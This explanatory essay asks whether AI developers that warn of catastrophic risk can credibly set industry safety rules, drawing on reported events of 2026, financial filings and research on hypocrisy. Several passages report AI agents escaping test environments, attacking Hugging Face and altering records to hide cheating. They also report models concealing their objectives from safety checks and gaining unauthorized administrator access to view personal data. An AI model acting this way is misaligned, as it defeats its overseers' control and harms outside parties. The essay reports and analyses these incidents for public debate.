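# Can AI developers who warn of danger credibly set safety rules for the industry?

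## What AI developers warn of, what they sell and how they set rules

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. The heads of several of them say the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, including loss of control over AI systems. The same companies make money from the technology and help write the rules meant to contain it. In September 2026 the companies, one of their former employees and the president of the United States quarreled publicly over this combination of roles.

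### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the AI industry. According to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because it took safety more seriously. He accused both companies of racing toward a superintelligence able to improve itself and of gambling with people's lives. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really understood the danger, and that Anthropic understood it better but could not leave the race because it feared a less careful rival would reach superintelligence first. Coxon wanted the leading American laboratories to agree on a pace for new capabilities and, if necessary, to pause.

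*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Speaking for himself, Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years above 10 percent. Nobody can check that personal judgment, but his admission that Anthropic had no plan is harder to dismiss, because he led the relevant research and still worked at the company.

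Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a 3,800-word essay calling on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when more than 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), the agents divided the labour through a message board and altered records to hide their cheating. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally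 misaligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei called for "pacing", in which training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, and studying them would have revealed little about how agents misbehave. Today's models can act coherently, and he believed that an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the risk. He also said that democracies should slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China's.

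His rivals agreed with him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly named xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, though he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at half past twelve that the frontier needed pacing. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Such general agreement committed them to little, since none of the three set a rate of progress or said who would measure it. Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to show that they meant the same thing by "slow".

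President Donald Trump rejected the whole argument on Monday, 14 September. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote on his social network (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026), and he likened the fear of AI to warnings about climate change. In other posts that day, he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). Trump also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. He meant the question to raise suspicion about their motives, but it could equally be a reason to believe them.

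Trump has since kept his position on rules, though in late September he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*.

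### The business behind the warnings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) had announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, sixty-eight days after the essay. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares cost $83 in the offering and traded at around $95 that afternoon. The company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), up from $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

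Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over twelve months, was $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the company's prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss mostly reflects accounting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, traced it to notes that Anthropic had to revalue when its shares rose and that investors have since in effect converted. Cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, at $3.9 billion. Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and had commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power.

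OpenAI is in a weaker position. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, no higher than two months earlier and 20 percent below what it had hoped for, and that it lost $13.5 billion on operations in the latest quarter. That loss exceeds all of Anthropic's operating losses to date combined. OpenAI has not listed, and in an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

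Economists would ask whether Altman's delay was a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere firm would lose too much by imitating it. Giving up a year of access to the stock market might qualify, but not if OpenAI had been unready to list anyway, which outsiders cannot easily tell. The stall in revenue does not settle the matter, because it began around the end of September, after Altman had spoken. The emphasis inside the company has since moved towards revenue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reported on 4 December that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made "time-discounted revenue" the company's "north star" in a memo, ahead of a listing planned for 2027. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have no listing to prepare for, because they belong to companies that listed long ago.

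Anthropic's legal form is meant to balance the two sides of its business. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, while the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and the employees together could overrule the trust.

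Mowshowitz also found that investors were given a milder account of the danger than the public. The prospectus mentions extinction only briefly. It commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators but puts off the rest of the pacing plan until the whole industry joins. Amodei's essay said companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz read the prospectus as making it the core of the business plan and stating that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. This is one reader's interpretation of a long legal document, in which a company has to list threats to its profits. The essay and the prospectus can both be honest, because a company that believes both that the race is dangerous and that it must win would write something like these two texts.

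Experts and the companies disagree about whether sales explain the warnings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The same report described the companies as using Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and its public calls date back at least to Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had just paused training of its most advanced models. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems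 that use AI to kill people.

### How a company sets rules for others

A private firm cannot legislate, but it can shape the rules other firms follow by publishing a policy that others copy, agreeing on commitments with its competitors, or drafting laws and lobbying for them.

AI developers usually publish their safety policies as internal frameworks, which set out how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its own models. A framework typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that are supposed to trigger stricter safeguards. It may also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Each framework formally applies to one company, but it can affect others when rivals imitate it or when lawmakers who need a workable text require every developer to do what one already does. In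 September, Amodei was counting on both. He committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or check its safety practices, access like that of employees, and he asked governments to make other developers do the same. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day. Amodei calls this mechanism a "race to the top", the hope that one firm's higher safety standards will push competitors to match them. Its weakness is that a company can rewrite its own voluntary policy.

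Commitments between firms go beyond imitation, because each company can make its own restraint conditional on everyone else's. Amodei's plan includes common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democratic countries. Such coordination may have begun, since OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. Antitrust law is an obstacle because it restricts deals between competitors, and Amodei wants governments to give this coordination legal support. The restriction is partly justified, because an agreement to slow down for safety looks from the outside much like an agreement among the largest sellers to hold back supply. Either agreement also leaves out the public and any smaller company that did not sign.

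Legislation applies to everyone, including firms and citizens who had no part in writing it. AI developers testify, lobby and supply text for bills, and in 2026 Anthropic drafted a federal bill. Congress could also use preemption, a provision that overrides state laws on the same subject, to replace a strict state rule with a looser national one. A company that helps draft a federal bill may therefore gain as much from the state rules it cancels as from its requirements.

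### Believing a company and obeying it

Whether developers who warn of danger can credibly set rules depends partly on whether their warning is believable and whether their interests distort the rules they propose. People argued about both in September. Trump said the warning was a hoax, while Hubinger, who had access to Anthropic's research, said it was correct. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose "another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when regulation favors the regulated industry's interests over the public's. A company could sincerely believe in the danger and still propose rules that suit it.

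Reports of Coxon's resignation immediately raised the question of whether Anthropic keeps its promises, because it had withdrawn a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted. Coxon also thought the company was not entitled to decide, arguing that starting to train a superintelligence should not be a decision that a private company makes on its internal chat software.

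His objection concerns legitimacy rather than honesty. Legitimacy is the right to make rules that others should follow, and a firm does not gain it by being honest or expert. It is separate from credibility, which is how much good reason outsiders have to believe a firm's warnings and to expect it to keep its promises.

Suppose a developer named Halden has twice stopped training a model when its framework required it, at a cost of billions, and outside evaluators have confirmed every risk estimate it has published. Its executives then decide among themselves how large a chance of catastrophe the public should bear in return for better medicines, and they press competitors to adopt that figure. Everyone has good reason to believe what Halden says about the risk, but nobody gave it the authority to choose how much of that risk other people should run.

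Suppose a parliament, after public hearings, passes a law that appoints a developer, Corvane, to write testing standards for the industry. Anyone may appeal against a standard, and parliament can revoke the appointment. Corvane has broken two of its last three safety promises and has understated its accidents. Its standards bind other firms because parliament had the authority to delegate the task, did so openly and can take it back. But outsiders would be foolish to rely on Corvane's word that a model is safe, or to expect Corvane to follow its own standards when nobody is checking.

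Better evidence of honesty would help Corvane but not Halden, whose problem is the one Coxon raised about the chat software. In September, the companies mostly offered evidence of honesty, such as access for evaluators and a delayed listing.

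## Whether selling AI discredits a warning about it

Critics often combine three charges against a company that sells AI while warning about it: that the warning is false, that the company does not believe it, and that the company acts against it. Trump's word "hoax" covered the first two. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a narrower complaint. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry.

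Selling AI supports the charge that a company is acting against its own warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. Suppose the owner of a ski resort posts an avalanche warning and keeps selling lift passes. The risk of an avalanche depends on the slope, the temperature and how much snow has fallen, and selling passes changes none of these. A skier who wants to know if the warning is true has to examine the snow or ask somebody who has.

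The sales are still some evidence of what the owner believes. An owner who expected an avalanche to kill one customer in ten would probably close the slope, so a skier can reasonably wonder whether he believes his own warning. But he may need the money badly enough to gamble with other people's lives, or he may think that his customers would otherwise go to the resort next door, which has no ski patrol. Keeping the slope open is good evidence that he doesn't believe the warning only if owners who did believe it would rarely do the same. For AI, one in ten is the low end of Amodei's estimate of the probability that it destroys humanity, which Nolan (2026) reported as between 10 and 25 percent in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Like an owner worried about the unpatrolled resort, Amodei sells because he believes that less careful rivals would build the technology anyway.

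Doubts about a company's sincerity can still indirectly weaken belief in the danger. Outsiders cannot examine models that a company has not released, so they depend on its word for part of what they know. If they stop trusting the company, they lose a reason to believe the warning but do not gain a reason to think it false. They then need evidence that does not depend on trusting the company. The July attack on Hugging Face is such evidence because the victim was another company.

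### Warnings as advertising and as distraction

People who accuse the companies of bad faith usually point to a motive. A company that says its product may one day overpower humanity also implies that the product is extremely capable, and can present itself as the careful supplier. The State of AI, a little-known site, argued before Anthropic published its prospectus that talking about extinction had for five years had unusually little downside for the company and had helped set its products apart. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News focused instead on the timing, mentioning the approaching midterm elections and the planned listings.

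A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a motive to do so. Makers of smoke alarms profit from warning about fires, and fires are a real danger. The theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising can also be tested. If talk of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic should have emphasized it in its prospectus. Mowshowitz found that the company instead played the danger down, writing about it in the passive voice and trying to sound like a normal business.

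Some of the warnings, such as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan, are also bad publicity. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising highly capable models, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead with a technology they thought could cause human extinction. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated such remarks as a nuisance for the listing. This counts against the idea that the companies warn in order to sell shares. But neither the prospectus nor the employees' remarks rule out the possibility that talk of extinction attracts customers, recruits or friendly lawmakers.

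Shoker objected that such talk distracts from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war, the environmental effects of data centers, uncontrolled hacking by AI agents and mass surveillance. Her objection can hold even if the warnings are true and sincere.

Shoker's point is weaker for hacking than for the rest of her list, because Amodei built his September essay around a hacking incident. It is stronger for surveillance and war, which played little part in the case for pacing. Showing that warnings about extinction displace other concerns would require evidence that journalists and lawmakers spend less time on those concerns when talk of extinction rises. Shoker knows OpenAI from the inside, but her remark is a judgment and doesn't provide that evidence. The displacement may not happen, since people who start to distrust an industry over one danger often start looking for others.

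The companies' replies meet only part of these charges. Anthropic has long called for regulation, which is a good answer to the charge that it invented the danger for its stock-market listing. That record is a poor answer to the charge that it uses fear to distinguish its products, since a company could pursue that strategy for years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's pause in training and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The strength of her reply depends on how substantial the pause is.

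### What a worried company would do

The one fact Karpf gave to support his complaint was that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic could have delayed. Its June announcement described the listing as an option and set no date, and that option was still open when Amodei published his essay. Mills (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that shareholders in a listed Anthropic will press it to build better models than its competitors, which could increasingly bring its commercial aims into conflict with its safety commitments.

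None of this shows that Amodei disbelieves his warning, and Karpf does not say it does. It is also unclear whether the listing makes Amodei a hypocrite, since it may not break any rule he urges on others. He asked companies to admit outside evaluators and slow down together, but not to stop selling or stay off the stock market.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, applied a better test, which is whether the company acts on the warning. Amodei said on television that he agreed with Coxon, who had warned specifically about recursive self-improvement. Olson replied that if he truly agreed, he would halt that research at his own company. As a precedent, she cited the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called in 1974 on certain gene-splicing experiments because they feared the hazards. She also disputed that stopping would ruin the business. She argued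 that Anthropic could earn a great deal by helping other firms, since many want smaller, cheaper models and most have not yet worked out how to use the technology they can already buy.

The biologists of 1974 had an advantage over Amodei, since few of them faced competitors with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. Under Olson's business plan, Anthropic's models would also gradually fall behind its rivals', and customers might leave. Still, she shows that the company had an option between racing and closing down, which makes its conduct harder to excuse as necessary.

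Hubinger offered a partial defense when he said that the risk from current models remained low and that he feared superintelligence built through recursive self-improvement. If so, the models Anthropic sells are not the ones it warns about. But the two are closely connected, because sales of current models help pay for the next one and current models may help build it. According to the prospectus passages that Nolan quoted, the company's models already write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research.

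### How far a warning should move an outsider

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes these arguments easier to compare. An outsider might begin by thinking a firm is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about the danger. The inputs that follow are invented.

Imagine 100 sincere firms and 100 insincere ones. Suppose 90 of the sincere firms would issue a warning, and 60 of the insincere ones would too, because a warning requires little sacrifice and brings good publicity. Of the 150 firms that warn, 90 are sincere, so a warning raises an outsider's estimate that a firm is sincere only from 50 to 60 percent. If warning required so much sacrifice that only 10 insincere firms would do it, while 90 sincere firms still would, the estimate would rise to 90 percent.

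The same method works for selling. If 80 of the sincere firms and all 100 of the insincere ones would sell AI, then 80 of the 180 sellers are sincere.

| What the outsider sees | Sincere firms that would do it | Insincere firms that would do it | Probability that the firm is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| A cheap warning | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| A costly warning | 90% | 10% | 90% |
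| The firm sells AI | 80% | 100% | about 44% |

On these numbers, selling AI counts only slightly against a firm's sincerity. The probability that a firm that warns and also sells is sincere is about 55 percent if the warning required little sacrifice, and about 88 percent if it required a large one. Both figures assume that issuing a warning doesn't change how likely a sincere or an insincere firm is to sell.

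The result depends most on how many sincere firms would sell AI. Someone who thinks that four out of five would refuse to sell so dangerous a product should go from 50 to about 17 percent confidence that a firm is sincere on learning that it sells. Their confidence should stay close to 50 percent if they think nearly every sincere firm would sell to keep the lead from careless rivals. People who argue about Anthropic's hypocrisy often disagree about how many sincere firms would sell, without saying so.

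Readers' prior views also affect how they judge a warning. Karpf remarked that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, because admirers will find responsible leadership in it and skeptics will find more salesmanship. Under Bayes' rule, even reasonable readers who start far apart can remain far apart after reading the same essay. A warning that requires little sacrifice from the developer raises a skeptic's confidence from 20 percent to about 27 percent, and an admirer's from 80 percent to about 86 percent.

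Even a 90 percent probability that the firm means what it says would not mean that AI has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, since sincere people are often wrong.

### Experiments on speakers who ignore their own advice

Psychologists have tested how audiences respond when a speaker's conduct does not match the message. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online surveys about climate researchers. Each participant read one of 18 randomly assigned short stories in which a researcher advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. The stories varied in what they revealed about the researcher's own carbon footprint. Americans were more willing to follow advice from researchers who kept their footprint small (Indiana University, *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible*, 2016). On a credibility scale from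 −1 to +1, researchers who used little energy at home averaged 0.55 and those who used a lot averaged 0.00.

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, repeated the test with 3,646 people and added a question about public policy. Participants read about a talk by a distinguished climate researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. At the end, an audience member asked about his home energy use. He had a modest house and a low bill in one version, and a large house and a high bill in the other. His credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one. Support for his policy, on a five-point scale, was about 0.2 points lower when he lived in the large house. The difference was statistically significant for every policy except renewable energy,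 which was the most popular.

The researcher's conduct hurt his credibility far more than it hurt support for his policy. Credibility fell by 22 percent of the scale's full range, and support by about 5 percent. Part of the fall in credibility came from how the team measured it, because one of the six items was whether the researcher's behavior was consistent with his advice, and participants had just read that it was not. The team treated belief in climate change as a view participants already held rather than measuring it as an outcome, so the results cannot show whether a hypocritical messenger makes people doubt the danger itself.

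The participants were more liberal than the American public, and they reported opinions and intentions rather than actions. But Attari and her colleagues cited research by Kraft-Todd and others, who found that advocates for solar panels persuaded far more people to install them when the advocates had installed their own.

In a further survey, 1,772 people read about researchers who had once used a great deal of energy but had since changed. The reformed researchers regained about as much credibility as people who had a small footprint to begin with. Partial reform, such as fitting efficient light bulbs and adjusting the thermostat, worked roughly as well as complete reform, such as moving to a smaller house and installing solar panels. If the public judges AI companies in the same way, a small, visible gesture could restore much of the trust that a large sacrifice would.

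Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people resent hypocrites because their condemnation of a bad act falsely implies that they don't commit it. In an online study, the team gave 619 participants four scenarios each, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Across the experiments, condemning an act did more to convince people of the speaker's good character than directly claiming to behave well. Participants also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who simply lied about their own conduct.

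The team then tested "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act and admitted that they committed it. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that participants thought them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Marks resembles an honest hypocrite when he says that commercial pressure is part of the reason developers continue. If the finding carries over to companies, such admissions should remove much of the resentment, but they would not make the technology safer.

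A 2023 experiment by Huppert and colleagues makes the value of candor less certain. It examined people who took nuanced positions on dishonesty, and according to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, admitting to moral nuance counted against a speaker even more than hypocrisy did. Jordan's honest hypocrites endorsed the rule and admitted breaking it, whereas a nuanced speaker says the rule has exceptions. Amodei's position is closer to the nuanced one, since he holds that AI could destroy humanity and that careful companies should build it. His audience may dislike that position even if he is open about it.

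These studies mostly measured how people feel about a speaker. Whether those feelings are justified depends on what the speaker gives up, which economists study in signaling theory.

### Costly signals and OpenAI's pause

A costly signal works only if it costs an insincere firm more than a sincere one. Suppose a firm gains B when outsiders believe it, and an act costs a sincere firm S and an insincere firm I. The act separates the two when S is less than B and B is less than I, because only the sincere firm then comes out ahead. A large expense that both could bear equally well would not distinguish them.

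A pause in training could be evidence that a developer believes its own warning. Any firm that pauses loses time to its rivals, but a firm that fears its own models loses less on balance, because it also lowers the chance of a disaster it cares about. The action also has to concern the danger the firm warns about. Anthropic lost federal customers after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but that refusal is better evidence of its view of governments than of its fear of extinction.

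OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of its restricted training environment. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

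Some of this supports OpenAI's credibility. It paused five days before telling the public, so it did not pause merely to have something to announce. Its condition for resuming concerned its own safeguards, not its rivals' actions. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access, which addresses the kind of failure that led to the pause.

But OpenAI gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted eleven days and did not interrupt sales. Four days after announcing it, OpenAI released a new model that it had placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), an article on a small French site. The company also resumed training before it had met the standard it was recommending. On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that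 developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It described full safety cases, which are detailed arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as something the company was still working towards.

An insincere firm would also have had good reasons to pause. OpenAI's containment had just failed, its agents had worried several federal agencies, and another escape that week would have been a legal and political disaster. If, to use invented numbers again, 90 percent of sincere firms and half of insincere ones would pause for eleven days in that position, the pause should raise an outsider's confidence that the firm is sincere from 50 to about 64 percent, only a little more than a warning that requires little sacrifice would.

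OpenAI's earlier slowdown in the summer may be better evidence, although it drew less attention. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the capability threshold that OpenAI calls critical for cybersecurity. An insincere firm has less reason to slow down over a forecast than over a widely reported accident.

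### Warnings in court and in a prospectus

A warning can also hurt the company that gives it when someone uses it against the company. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that several practices are unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. When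 that account appeared the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

For Anthropic and OpenAI, a court order of this kind would halt their main business, so their warnings now carry a real risk. That risk does not make their earlier warnings more credible, because executives gave them before anyone had sued, and a risk adds credibility only if the speaker expected it. The suit also does not single out the firms that warned most. The plaintiffs can quote one company's warning against the whole industry, so a developer that had kept quiet might have been sued anyway.

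Since 12 November, every executive has known that a plaintiff may read their warnings to a judge, so those who still speak plainly deserve more belief than before. But the same threat may silence sincere people. In the example of the 200 firms, suppose legal risk left only 45 sincere and 10 insincere firms willing to warn. A warning would still raise the probability that a firm is sincere to 82 percent, but more than half of the sincere firms would say nothing, and the public would hear less about the danger.

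Securities filings seem to offer a stricter test than essays. The State of AI argued that Anthropic would have to put its beliefs about risk into a document that its officers and directors sign and that large banks underwrite. The company filed that document on 26 October. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, by Mills's count, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

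A risk warning in a prospectus reveals less about a company's beliefs than it seems to, because the law encourages disclosure. American companies can face liability for omitting a material risk, but shareholders rarely sue over a disclosed risk that never materializes. A company that privately dismissed the risk of human extinction would still have good reason to mention it, particularly if its chief executive had discussed it on television. The regulator doesn't vouch for these warnings either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy or adequacy.

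The specific admissions count for more than the general ones, because outsiders can check them and they may put off customers. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and looked at an individual's personal information. The company also admitted that its models' abilities might advance faster than it could develop and test safety measures for them. The record offering went ahead less than four weeks later, which suggests that these admissions did not worry investors much.

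## The argument that careful developers make AI safer by building and selling it

Since 2023, Anthropic has argued that a company worried about AI can make the technology safer by building and selling frontier models. OpenAI makes a related argument about releasing models to the public gradually. If the companies are right, selling AI is compatible with warning about it, and a careful developer that stayed out of the market would leave the world more dangerous.

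### The argument in the companies' own texts

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the founding version of this argument. The company thought that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It reasoned that safety researchers had to study the largest models, so they needed an organization that could work with such models and put safety first. It admitted that safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

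Anthropic also described when it would change course. If safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. If the problem looked nearly that hard, it might work towards halting AI progress while research caught up. It added that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, so it should assume it might be in such a situation until it had good evidence otherwise.

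Anthropic restated the case in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to shape its models' character. *Claude's Constitution* calls the strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. It adds that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

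In September, Amodei described the same strategy as a "middle way". He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore set out to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers would compete on safety. By then, he no longer thought this was enough unless the industry also slowed down.

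OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment, meaning gradual release so that society can learn and adapt. An early form of it was the company's release of its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and pass laws, while the developer learns from mistakes when less is at stake. OpenAI, too, acknowledged that the balance of benefits and risks might shift, and said it would then change its plans.

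The argument assumes that powerful AI will arrive whether or not a careful firm builds it. It also assumes that useful safety research requires frontier models, and that staying at the frontier requires revenue. A leading firm must be able to raise its rivals' standards and influence the law, and gradual release must expose problems early. The argument also requires that a careful competitor speeds up AI development by only a small, acceptable amount.

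### Whether powerful AI would arrive anyway

The claim that powerful AI is coming "regardless" can mean regardless of what one company does, or regardless of what all companies and governments do together. There is good evidence for the first claim. Several developers now train models at or near the frontier, and if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers and many of its researchers could move to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's bet depends only on this weaker claim. The stronger claim conflicts with Amodei's plan to pace AI development, since pacing works only if developers and governments can change the speed by acting together.

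The early history of the race is the best objection even to the weaker claim. In 2019, while at OpenAI, members of Anthropic's founding team worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. By Anthropic's account, the team then led the effort to train GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Google's leaders and Chinese investors committed fully only after ChatGPT showed that people wanted the product.

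According to Hao, Anthropic's founders helped start the race they now cite as a reason for taking part. Somebody else would probably have scaled up language models eventually, since Google had invented the underlying design and anyone with enough computers could have discovered the scaling laws. But that may have taken years longer, and a delay can be valuable even if the technology still arrives. A company that defends its work by saying the technology is inevitable therefore has to estimate how much sooner the technology arrives because of that work.

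### Frontier models and the money to build them

Anthropic gave several reasons in 2023 for studying large models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them could show it convincingly.

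The July attack on Hugging Face supports this premise, since the models of 2023 could not have organized one like it. Amodei compared aligning those older models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, also treats access to frontier models as necessary for the company's safety work, which would suffer if Anthropic ran short of computing power or botched a major training run.

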